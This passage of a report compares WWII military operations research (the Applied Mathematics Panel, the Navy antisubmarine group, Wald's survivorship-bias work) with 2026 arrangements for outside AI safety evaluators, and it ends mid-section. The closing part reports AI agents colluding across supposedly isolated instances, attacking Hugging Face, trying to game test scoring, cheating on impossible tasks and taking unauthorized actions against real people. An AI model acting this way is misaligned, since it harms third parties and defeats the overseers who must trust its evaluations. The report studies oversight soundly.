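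Baxter makes a serious argument for keeping weapons research at a distance from officers. He says that officers are too busy in wartime to think deeply about technical problems, that the most open-minded ones are usually at the front, and that temporary civilian staff can take risks that permanent staff cannot. His best example is the proximity fuze, which he believes would never have appeared without a free civilian organization. But the fuze also shows the limits of his argument. Once the Army had the shells, somebody had to work out how to use them, and the scientists and gunners needed to talk to each other to do that.

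Bush's policy also created a practical problem. Within a year of America's entry into the war, the services had begun to form their own groups, but they had trouble finding scientists and asked the OSRD for help. Some of Bush's own section heads then opposed the policy. John Tate, the physicist in charge of undersea warfare research, supported an antisubmarine group for the Navy, and Weaver also disagreed with Bush.

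Bush gave way in October 1943, when the OSRD set up the Office of Field Service to supply scientists to military commands. Karl Compton, who had recruited Weaver for the Panel, became chief of the new office. Rau argues that operations research came to the United States in spite of Bush and the OSRD, though veterans of the field later gave them much of the credit. The Navy's group had been working for a year and a half before the office existed, which supports Rau's argument. But Bush did agree to an arrangement that went against his own design, and he put a close colleague in charge of it.

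### The Navy's antisubmarine group

In the spring of 1942 German submarines were sinking ships close to the American coast. Captain Wilder Baker, who led the Atlantic Fleet's antisubmarine unit, asked for scientists, and in April the NDRC set up a group through a contract between the OSRD and Columbia University. Philip Morse of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the group, which was separate from the Columbia statistical group that began work that summer. According to HistoryNet, Morse recruited half a dozen colleagues from other projects in two months. About half of the group's members were mathematicians.

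The Air Ministry's history credits a 1941 paper by the British physicist Patrick Blackett with inspiring the group. The paper was about placing scientists where they could advise operational commanders.

In June 1942 the main part of the group moved to Washington to join the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, the commander of the United States Fleet. The Navy had traditionally been very reluctant to give civilians any authority, and neither side quite knew how the arrangement should work. Morse remembered that officers never seemed to know "whether to ask us or order us to do things".

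The group put more than half of its effort into field work in its first year, and more than a third over its 43 months. Members served in Boston, New York, Miami, Newfoundland, Trinidad, Brazil, Casablanca and London. In New York and Miami they saw detailed records of operations and helped plan new ones. The member at Casablanca helped design a barrier of aircraft and destroyers across the Strait of Gibraltar, which the group credited with trapping three submarines. One member went on a submarine's war patrol, and another spent several weeks on ships off Okinawa during the worst of the suicide attacks.

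At least two members of the group helped design trials, analyze the results and write the reports at a naval testing unit that opened in 1943 and was first based at Quonset, Rhode Island. The group could therefore test ideas on real aircraft and ships without waiting for an invitation to someone else's proving ground.

Staff in the field and in the office depended on each other. A man recently returned from a base was responsible for looking after the interests of those still there, sending them news of developments they could use and passing their results to the right people in the Navy. The Panel's technical aides did similar work, but the Navy group could choose someone who had just worked in the field himself.

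The group's work on a new German torpedo shows what this contact made possible. The torpedo, which the Germans first used in September 1943, steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers. Before it came into full use, members of the group pieced together a description from prisoners' statements, other intelligence and the first few shots. They persuaded an NDRC laboratory to build a copy of its presumed controls, which led to an important change in the Navy's instructions. They also helped test countermeasures, and the Allies were producing a simple one by the time the Germans were mass-producing the torpedo. The group claimed that the torpedo then hit only one or two destroyers a month.

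These claims come from the group's own review of its work, written as it prepared to move to a peacetime Navy contract, so it had an incentive to present its plan of organization as a success. But the Navy's decision to keep funding the group is some evidence that its clients agreed.

### What each arrangement gained and lost

| | The Panel | The Navy group |
|---|---|---|
| **Where people worked** | Mostly in university groups | At fleet headquarters and naval bases |
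| **Clients** | Both services and the NDRC's divisions | Mainly the Navy |
| **Data** | Reports, officers' estimates and figures from analysts overseas | The Navy's own records and members' observations |
| **Short answers** | Informal advice | A memorandum to the officer who asked |
| **Longer work** | A numbered study, after the committee's approval | A written study, usually when the research took more than a few days |
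| **Choice of problems** | Weaver and a committee of mathematicians | The group and the naval staff it served |

The Navy group's greatest advantage was its data. Its central office received about 1,600 reports a month on average, and by the summer of 1945 nearly all the important records of the naval war were on punched cards. The Panel used its punched-card machines mainly to calculate the expected results of bombing patterns, while the Navy group could also use its machines to count what had happened in the war.

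Some decisions depended on such a count. German submarines began to carry receivers that detected an approaching aircraft's radar, which gave them time to dive. The Navy could counter the receivers, but doing so made its own searches less effective. In an invented example, the countermeasure defeats the receivers completely but reduces all sightings by a fifth, while a working receiver lets a submarine avoid half the sightings it would otherwise suffer.

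- If 20 percent of submarines have working receivers, the aircraft lose 10 percent of their sightings without the countermeasure and 20 percent with it, so they should wait.
- If 60 percent have them, the aircraft lose 30 percent without the countermeasure and 20 percent with it, so they should use it.
- The two losses are equal at 40 percent.

The Germans would not reveal when they had passed that point, so the group applied statistical tests to the sighting records to judge when the receivers had become effective enough to justify the change. A university group that received the same records months later could have run the same tests, but the answer would have come too late.

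Being at headquarters also saved time. An officer with a small question could get a memorandum from someone in the same organization, while a formal study by the Panel had to wait for a weekly committee meeting. It saved less time on questions like the fuze settings, where someone at Columbia already knew the subject and could answer informally.

In return, the Panel could take on work that no single command would have paid for. The Navy group worked only on antisubmarine warfare for its first year and a half because the problem was urgent. Its members also found time for theory and wrote a textbook on searching for targets and screening convoys, but its section for general mathematical questions averaged only five people in 1945. The Panel had whole university groups for hard calculations, and it could apply a method developed for one client to another client's problems.

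Independence is harder to compare, because a scientist can be independent of some people but not of others. A former British analyst, writing in MIT Technology Review, says that the crew of almost every ship or aircraft that dropped a depth charge near a submarine was inclined to claim a kill. The British navy needed scientists who would judge the evidence impartially. Blackett's group did so effectively; it worked for the navy but was independent of the crews whose claims it checked. Bomber Command had the same need, since its crews often reported destroying targets that their photographs showed they had missed by miles.

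The Panel's mathematicians were also independent of the commanders. No admiral could order them to study something, and they did not need a headquarters' goodwill to continue their work. But their independence was less useful because they rarely saw the evidence they needed to contradict a commander's account of his own operations. Morse's people had that evidence and could tell the Navy that a tactic was failing, but they depended on its officers for access and could not publish their disagreement.

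Bush's fear that field work would put scientists under military control was only partly justified. British scientists overseas wore uniforms and held honorary commissions, but the Navy group's members remained civilian employees under contract, first through Columbia and from January 1944 under the Office of Field Service. The contract protected their jobs and gave them a way back to civilian life, but it could not shield them from ordinary pressure to agree with the officers they worked beside. Their influence also depended a good deal on personal standing. The former British analyst counts Blackett's scientific reputation among his enormous advantages, which suggests the same arrangement might have worked less well with someone unknown in charge.

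### Clearance and secrecy

Clearance, which the OSRD's business office arranged, did not guarantee that a researcher would see the right records. Wilks's bombing researchers had approval to work on secret problems but still knew too little about the theaters. The Navy group was much better informed because it worked at headquarters, where it could find out what records existed and ask for them.

Secrecy rules also limited who could read the answers. The Navy group usually sent a reply of limited interest to the officer who had asked, and it sometimes distributed a sensitive study to only one or two offices. As a result, another office with the same problem might never learn that someone had solved it. The group's central files, which held about 15,000 items by the end of the war, reduced this risk within the Navy. Its members in London exchanged reports with British scientists through official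 channels, partly to avoid repeating their work.

The proximity fuze shows another drawback of secrecy. The shells that Axelson fired were so new and closely controlled that few officers could have learned to use them before the offensive. Researchers who had worked on the fuze may therefore have known more about its behavior than the artillerymen did, which would explain why officers valued a day with them so highly.

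Secrecy may also have delayed the spread of the groups' methods. Wald designed his sequential test in April 1943. Columbia University Press published the Statistical Research Group's handbook of applications, *Sequential analysis of statistical data*, in 1945, and Wald's own book followed in 1947. Some of that time went into working out the theory and writing it up, so we cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the delay was due to security.

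Wald's memoranda on damaged aircraft were not published until 1980. CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, notes that some copies had circulated before then and that analysts had applied his method to data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. People with access to military research could therefore use the method for decades before most statisticians could read about it.

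## What the clients did with the results

Wallis's 1980 memoir gives examples of the advice clients got from the Columbia group. The examples, which Conversable Economist repeats, include advice on mixing the ammunition in aircraft machine guns and checking the quality of rocket fuel. Each piece of advice had an obvious user, such as the armorer who loaded the guns or the inspector who accepted or rejected a batch of fuel. The examples don't include combat results, which the group had little chance of getting.

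Even good combat records would often not have shown whether the Panel's advice helped. Suppose a better mixture of ammunition raised a gunner's chance of bringing down an attacking fighter from 10 to 12 percent. A standard statistical test would need about 3,800 attacks with each mixture to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and the crews would have to meet similar fighters in similar conditions throughout. For most of the Panel's work, we can find out whether a client used an answer but can only guess how much it helped.

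### Sampling plans in war factories

The best-documented use is of sequential sampling, the Columbia group's method for ending an inspection early. In March 1945 the Quartermaster General, whose corps bought much of the Army's clothing and equipment, wrote to the War Department's liaison officer for the NDRC. His corps had used sequential sampling for about a year, and he wanted to give the method to its contractors without security restrictions. He thought quality was poor mainly because manufacturers did not notice a process going wrong until they had made many defective items, and that they would notice sooner if they used the method in their own factories.

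This and similar requests led to the declassification of the work. The Quartermaster Corps reported in October 1945 that it had set up at least 6,000 sequential sampling plans and had been adding 500 a month in the last months of the war. Several Navy bureaus wanted a manual that also covered older kinds of sampling, and the Panel expanded the manual into a book, *Sampling Inspection*.

Weaver gives these figures in the final report of the National Defense Research Committee. They are good evidence because they come from the client and count something definite, but they do not show how much money or material the plans saved. The Quartermaster General thought that even a 1 percent reduction in defective goods would save the government a great deal, but this was his opinion of what was possible, not a measurement. Nearly 4,000 plans were in operation at the peak, so at least 2,000 of the 6,000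 must have stopped before the last ones started. Most of these probably ended with the contracts they served, though some inspectors may have abandoned the method.

The Panel often sent statisticians along with its methods. They spent between two months and two years as consultants to military offices, where they set up sampling plans and helped introduce quality control in rocket production. Weaver considered this some of the Panel's most useful work. Unlike someone who only wrote a report, a consultant who stayed could see whether inspectors were following a plan correctly.

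### Gunners who aimed the wrong way

In January 1944 Brigadier General Robert Harper, who dealt with training for the Army Air Forces, wrote to Vannevar Bush that the problems of gunners on American bombers were "probably the most critical" the Air Forces then faced. The gunners had not thoroughly learned the rules for aiming at a moving fighter, and in many cases the rules would have been inadequate anyway. Some gunners were aiming off in exactly the wrong direction.

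The mistake was easy to make. A bullet fired sideways from a bomber keeps the bomber's forward speed. If the bomber flies at 400 feet per second and the bullet takes half a second to reach a fighter, the bullet drifts 200 feet forward on the way. The gunner must therefore aim about 200 feet behind a fighter flying straight in from the side, toward the bomber's own tail. A gunner on the ground would not need this correction.

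Harper asked the Panel to recruit mathematicians who could adapt to life in the field, train them for two months in the United States, and send them to the operations research sections overseas. The Panel had already been studying the aiming rules and knew many of the country's mathematicians, so it finished the job quickly. It also became much closer to the Air Forces' analysts and their gunnery school.

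In this case the client acted on the results, since the mathematicians went to the theaters to work on gunnery. Weaver does not report how many more fighters the gunners shot down afterwards. Combat experience and better sights were probably also changing the gunners' results, so the mathematicians' contribution would have been hard to isolate.

### The B-29 project

The B-29 project, contract AC-92, began with a broader request from Army Air Forces headquarters, which asked the NDRC to help determine the most effective tactical use of the new bomber. William Thomas's *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes what the Panel proposed and how the Air Forces' leaders reacted.

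| Part of the project | Subject | Reaction of the Air Forces' leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental flights near Alamogordo, with the Second Air Force | How bombers and fighters performed against each other | Real interest |
| Light models in Pasadena | How a formation's fire spreads around it | Support, after some time |
| Fire control tests, gun cameras at Eglin Field, and work with General Electric | The bomber's guns and aiming equipment | Cool |
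| Studies with the NDRC's Applied Psychology Panel | Gunners' perception and reaction times | Cool |
| Calculations of vulnerability and antiaircraft risk | The chance of losing an aircraft | Cool |
| Princeton's general studies | The effectiveness and economics of bombing | No interest |

The light models used lamps in place of guns, replacing a dangerous and expensive experiment with a cheap one. Light from a lamp and bullets from a gun that scatters its shots both spread out as they travel. Doubling the distance cuts the brightness to a quarter and the number of bullets passing through each square foot to about a quarter. The brightness at a point could therefore represent the density of fire a fighter would meet there. The researchers could compare arrangements of guns and aircraft without firing a shot, though a lamp could not reproduce a gunner's mistakes.

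The Pasadena work also produced films showing how a formation's firepower changed as a fighter circled it. Weaver regarded the films as an indirect result of the optical work. The president of the Army Air Forces Board, which the Panel's statisticians also advised, thought they gave airmen the best idea yet of the relative effect of this fire. Officers flew some of the films to the Marianas, the Pacific islands from which B-29s were bombing Japan, where General Curtis LeMay and many gunnery officers watched them. We don't know whether any commander changed his formations because of the films.

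Princeton's studies would have connected these results. In an invented example, tests with light models show that one formation puts an average of three bullets into a fighter attacking from ahead but only one into a fighter attacking from behind, while a second formation puts two into either. The first formation is better only if more than half the attacks come from ahead. Light models can't measure that share, so someone has to get it from flights against fighters or from combat records and combine it with the light-model results.

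This supports Weaver's view that the tests had to be planned together. If the Pasadena researchers had known in advance that the choice depended on the direction of attack, they could have told the crews in New Mexico what to record. But the Air Forces' leaders supported the parts that would produce a result without the others. A gunnery officer could understand a film at once, but he couldn't use a general theory of bombing until other people had finished their work.

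The Air Forces had asked for the most effective use of the bomber, so Weaver could fairly say he was answering their request. But he apparently didn't persuade the people who had to act on the answer that the theory was part of it.

### Weaver's case for analysis

Weaver set out what he had learned in "Comments on a General Theory of Air Warfare", a report dated January 1946. The disappointment over the B-29 had led him to think about how officers made decisions, such as choosing a new radar bombsight, when no one could know everything that mattered.

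He imagined a machine he called the Tactical-Strategic Computer. Its user would enter the conditions of a mission and the prevailing assumptions about how missions worked. The machine would calculate how each choice affected the result, and it might even try every combination, which would have been a very large calculation. A mission with ten decisions and three options for each has 59,049 combinations.

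Thomas reads the machine as an illustration of Weaver's argument about planning, not a promise that mathematics could find the perfect mission. Weaver argued that people would make plans with or without good information, and that every plan compared options. He thought that the comparison "has to be made either by analysis, or magic, or blind guess". An officer who relied on common sense was also analyzing, but in a disorganized way, and no one else could check his assumptions because he did not write them down. Weaver also valued the machine because it would show where more tests were most likely to change a decision.

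One difficulty with this argument is that an officer can know things he cannot easily put into numbers, such as how tired a squadron is. A calculation that leaves these out can be more explicit than his judgment and still give worse advice. Weaver's answer was to push analysis only as far as it was usable. He also called his ideas incomplete and included arguments against constructing such a theory. He was right that hidden assumptions are hard to correct, but this does not prove that the Air Forces' leaders were wrong to refuse the Princeton studies, because the studies had to improve on their judgment in the time available.

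A more willing client took up the idea after the war. Thomas writes that archival evidence links Weaver's way of using mathematics to the beginnings of systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force. Systems analysis compares whole combinations of weapons and plans, much as Weaver had wanted to do for the B-29.

### Answers that arrived too early or too late

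Some results had no immediate wartime use because the client could not yet test them. The Panel's mathematicians worked out a theory of underwater jet propulsion, but experiments had not advanced far enough to check it. Weaver presented the theory as a guide for later work.

Other results went out of date. In 1946 Wilks wrote that the atomic bomb had made much of the accuracy analysis for ordinary bombs obsolete. He thought the same kind of analysis would now have to cover guided missiles and the defenses against them. The methods could still be useful, but few people would need the old tables.

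The final report was confidential when the Panel delivered it. Its cover sheet cites a memorandum of August 1960 and a letter of May 1966 as the authority for declassifying and releasing it. The services had copies, but civilian statisticians had to wait at least fourteen years to learn how the Panel had estimated bombing errors.

### What Abraham Wald wrote about damaged aircraft

During the war, Wald wrote eight memoranda on estimating an aircraft's vulnerability from the damage to aircraft that returned. This work is now the best known, but it took the longest to reach the public, when the Center for Naval Analyses published the memoranda as Wald (1980).

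According to Casselman, who went through the memoranda for the American Mathematical Society, five of the eight deal with estimating how likely an aircraft is to survive a hit. The analyst knows how many aircraft went out, how many returned, and how many hits each returning aircraft had taken, but nobody can count the hits on the aircraft that did not return.

In Wald's example, 400 aircraft go out and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing aircraft, so 80 aircraft must have taken at least one hit. He also assumed that no aircraft took more than five hits. A rough first assumption is that an aircraft has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit.

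1. Of the 80 aircraft, 80q survive the first hit. We know that 32 of them went home with only one hit, so 80q − 32 took a second.
2. A fraction q of this group survives the second hit. Subtracting the 20 aircraft that went home with two hits leaves the number that took a third.
3. Repeating this for the third, fourth and fifth hits must leave nobody at the end.
4. The numbers come out this way only if q is about 0.851. Each hit therefore has about a 15 percent chance of bringing the aircraft down.

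By the same calculation, about 12 of the missing aircraft went down on the first hit, 5 on the second and 3 on later ones.

But other answers fit the same data. If the first hit has a 10 percent chance of bringing an aircraft down and each later hit has a 20 percent chance, the calculation also leaves no aircraft at the end, but then only 8 of the missing aircraft fell to the first hit. Wald therefore assumed only that damage never makes an aircraft safer, and looked for upper and lower limits on the chance of survival. The Columbia group's fighter study also used ranges where nobody had a measurement.

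One of the eight memoranda deals with the vulnerability of different parts of an aircraft. As an invented example, suppose that the engines make up a fifth of the area an enemy can hit, that hits fall evenly over the aircraft, and that each aircraft takes one hit. If engine hits were no more dangerous than others, we would expect 20 of every 100 hits on returning aircraft to be on the engines. If there are only 8, an aircraft hit in the engines was only about a third as likely to return as one hit elsewhere.

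### The story about armor

In the popular version of this work, officers show Wald bombers that returned with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and ask how much armor to put there. Wald tells them to armor the engines instead, because the aircraft hit in the engines did not come back. The officers take his advice. The story is now a standard example of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

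The evidence supports some parts of this story much better than others.

- **Officers wanted to armor the wrong places.** Wallis wrote in 1980 that the military tended to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning aircraft. This is a recollection from 37 years later.
- **Wald saw the mistake.** Wallis described the reasoning clearly, and Wald's memorandum on the parts of an aircraft allows for the missing ones.
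- **Wald told officers to armor the engines.** The memoranda do not advise the military on what to do, which fits the Columbia group's usual policy.
- **The military moved its armor.** Neither Wallis nor the memoranda mention this.

Casselman at first treated everything outside the memoranda and Wallis's main article as fiction, or at best a plausible reconstruction. After the statistician Stephen Stigler showed him Wallis's additional note, he admitted that he had been too indignant. Stigler's father, George, had belonged to the Columbia group, and Stigler remembered him and Wallis talking about this work. Stephen Stigler mentioned it in a 1989 letter to *Nature* about trilobite fossils, and Casselman thinks this letter may have started the later retellings.

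The documents show that Wald's work was a careful method, backed by a hundred pages of mathematics, that an analyst could apply to many sets of data. The story about armor makes it look like a quick insight with an immediate result. The method's later use on data from Korea and Vietnam is much better evidence of its value than that story.

The delay was partly an accident, because Wallis had kept the memoranda at home with other papers. The Quartermaster Corps had asked for sequential analysis to be released, but no client seems to have pressed for the release of the aircraft memoranda, which industry had less reason to want.

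### Did the arrangement work?

Participants generally thought so, including Rees about the ship-speed study and Wallis about his quality control courses. Bush and Conant, who signed a foreword to the final report, thought the highest tribute to the mathematicians might be "the complete lack of astonishment which greeted their contributions". This is odd evidence, since clients who paid little attention would not have been astonished either.

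Larry Owens's 1989 essay on Weaver and the Panel describes Weaver's troubles with Neyman and other mathematicians, and makes the Panel look much harder to run than the memoirs suggest. Both accounts can be largely right. The Panel could have quarreled with some of its best mathematicians and still given its clients good answers, though it might have given better ones with their full cooperation.

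Weaver's writing supports some of the criticism. He recorded that an important client was indifferent to the part of the B-29 project that Weaver cared about most. This account and Wilks's admission of waste in the bombing work deserve more weight than the participants' general praise.

What the clients did is better evidence of the work's value than anyone's opinion. They kept sending requests, and the Navy took over the cost of some of the Princeton group's work, a set of tables on the effects of naval gunfire for fleet headquarters. The Panel had delivered nine basic reports on this work by the time the Navy's own contract began on June 1, 1945.

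The services also kept hiring economists after the war. Guglielmo (2008), in *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II*, concludes that they did so because economists had been useful during it. His study covers the Columbia group, but also economists who estimated German casualties and others who helped choose bombing targets, so his conclusion supports the use of academic specialists in general more than the Panel's way of organizing them.

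We can't tell how much the Panel added, because it had no comparison group of similar questions that clients had to answer without its help. The services had their own mathematicians, and the Navy had its antisubmarine analysts, so some clients would probably have found reasonable answers elsewhere. The committee also preferred problems on which it expected to make practical progress. This was sensible, but it means the Panel's record would look good even if the committee had mostly picked easy questions.

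The requests that the committee turned down could help show how much the Panel's work mattered. If the clients it refused did nearly as well as those it helped, the work mattered less than the participants thought. It mattered more if the refused clients made serious mistakes that a calculation would have prevented. The test would be imperfect, since the committee may have refused those requests because nobody could have answered them.

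### Why patents do not measure the Panel

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, measured the effects of the OSRD as a whole, using data on all the inventions it funded. They found that its wartime research helped to create clusters of technology firms and jobs across the United States, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. It also shifted American innovation toward the technologies the OSRD had supported. They favor the explanation that firms and inventors benefited from being near others in the same field, so an early advantage kept growing.

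The NBER summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* puts the wartime R&D program at more than 2,200 contracts and roughly $7.4 billion in current dollars. The Panel's university groups held only a small part of these contracts, so the program could have had a large effect on post-war innovation even if the Panel had none.

Patent counts would miss most of the Panel's work in any case. According to *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, the research counted patents. This makes sense for an agency that mostly paid for new devices, but the Panel's groups produced tables, formulas and advice, which hardly ever led to patents of their own.

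Such a count could miss the Panel's work on the T-28, a gun predictor that used a sphere wound with electrical wire to calculate where a target would be. The ideal winding was well known, but in practice the wire had to lie in grooves, which changed the electrical field. The Panel worked out formulas for the grooved sphere, and according to Weaver the predictor could not have been accurate enough without them. Any patent on the predictor would have credited the engineers who designed it.

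It is also hard to trace the effects of this work by location. New technology firms near a large wartime laboratory might owe something to its research, but Columbia's sampling plans went to factories all over the country. Columbia also had other wartime research contracts, so even if new firms had clustered in New York, we could not tell what its statisticians had contributed.

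## What the wartime arrangement suggests for rapid-response AI safety units

The Panel's effect on the war is hard to measure, but its procedure is well documented, so we can compare it with how outside groups now handle urgent questions about AI safety. Three cases from 2026 offer enough detail for this comparison. All three involve AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

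The organizations involved cite precedents other than the Panel. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the AI company Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, as it explains in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This report infers the comparison with the Panel, and the practices it suggests, from the records on each side.

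### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

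The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI has found no resulting harm.

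The embedded evaluators are meant to work over a longer period. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had started there by October 15. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

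| | The Panel | Hugging Face investigation | AISI's test runs | METR inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asks** | Services and NDRC divisions | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Choice of questions** | Weaver and his committee | OpenAI and the investigators | AISI | Broad remit over risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
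| **Who pays** | OSRD | No fee, but free computing from OpenAI | British government | Anthropic expected nonprofits to use their own funds | No fee for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing |
| **Access** | Reports, officers' estimates, some combat data | Records OpenAI supplied and nine of its researchers | Its own records | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff |
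| **Interpreters** | Technical aides | OpenAI's researchers | None needed | Anthropic's staff | Mainly staff OpenAI has approved |
| **Time** | Quick advice, slower studies | Four weeks | One week to publish | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| **Publication** | Mostly secret during the war | Public, after OpenAI's redactions | Public | Public, with limited redactions | Public, after OpenAI's redactions |

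### Who chooses the questions

The Panel's clients asked the questions, but Weaver and a committee of mathematicians decided which ones to take up. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the period the investigators would cover, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six of them closely matched METR's already published list of questions that such an inquiry should ask.

OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The question was a good one, even though a company might welcome an answer that blames the test. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the specified route, and the investigators found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. AISI found a similar problem, since mistakes in some of its instructions led agents to believe they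 could not solve the exercise within the rules.

The agreed list left out three topics from METR's earlier list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, but this was also out of scope. We can therefore learn a great deal from the investigation about what happened in one week, but much less about why the models were inclined to behave that way.

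The Panel's committee could misjudge what mattered, but none of its members was the subject of a study. At Anthropic, METR may assess risks, incidents and safety practices generally. OpenAI has given METR a narrower subject, its largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR is to set its own priorities within that run.

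### Money and access

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but they used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. Transluce has accepted similar terms, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the company, but somebody else has to pay the evaluators' salaries. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the work and how it could become a viable business.

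Anthropic funds the consulting firm Accenture directly, but it also planned pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

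The OSRD's contracts avoided this problem because a third party covered the universities' costs and the client paid nothing. But the Panel's researchers often lacked data. An evaluator inside a company works closer to the evidence, but the company decides how much of it the evaluator sees.

In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. For their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had selected. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much more complete set of 1,196. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

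A random sample of 100 measures a share of that size to within about six percentage points, so the check was strong enough to show whether OpenAI had withheld many of the transcripts, as long as the list of messages was complete. The investigators mostly relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was, although they also looked for signs that agents had deleted messages and examined the discarded entries with an OpenAI researcher.

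Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Wilks made a similar complaint about the Panel's distance from the war theaters. METR's position at Anthropic is more like that of the Navy's antisubmarine group, which worked at fleet headquarters. METR's six staff there have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

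OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It will see a handful of models, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but he argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI presents the pilots as the first phase of a longer program. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

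### The people in between

Mina Rees and her aides turned a client's question into one that mathematicians could answer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own researchers did much of this work by explaining how they had built the datasets and what they thought the agents had been doing. The investigators spoke with nine of these researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

The investigators also depended on AI to read the transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, only part of which the investigators could check. Columbia's human computers did arithmetic that a researcher could repeat, whereas the AI agents had to judge which passages mattered, and their errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it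 lied in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI's pilots restrict conversations like the one in which Captain Schuyler gave Wallis the idea for sequential analysis. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell the company before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" and criticized the assessors' lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

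Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistakes but also gives it some control over facts that only its staff know. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Employees may have their own reasons for caution. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be less willing to volunteer remarks that evaluators would find useful.

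### How quickly the answers came

The Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, with only six days at OpenAI's offices.

1. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the incident.
2. On July 29, the investigators agreed on the questions with OpenAI and started work on site that evening. OpenAI (2026) said the same day that their assessment would inform its own technical report.
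3. The planned visit ended on July 31.
4. They returned on August 5 and 6 to find out how OpenAI had put the datasets together.
5. They returned again on August 15 and 16 to study the larger set of transcripts.
6. They published on August 26.

AISI was faster, stopping the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of its security alert on July 28. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported AISI's findings on August 4. AISI owned the systems and held the records, so it did not have to ask anyone for them. But because it was investigating its own mistake, it planned to ask METR for an independent review.

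The embedded evaluations took longer to start than the wartime contracts did. METR began at Anthropic about a month after Altman's pledge. OpenAI announced its assessors nine weeks after the pledge, with Transluce due to start in early December. The NDRC could review a contract within a week, and most contractors started work on a letter of intent.

### Who may publish

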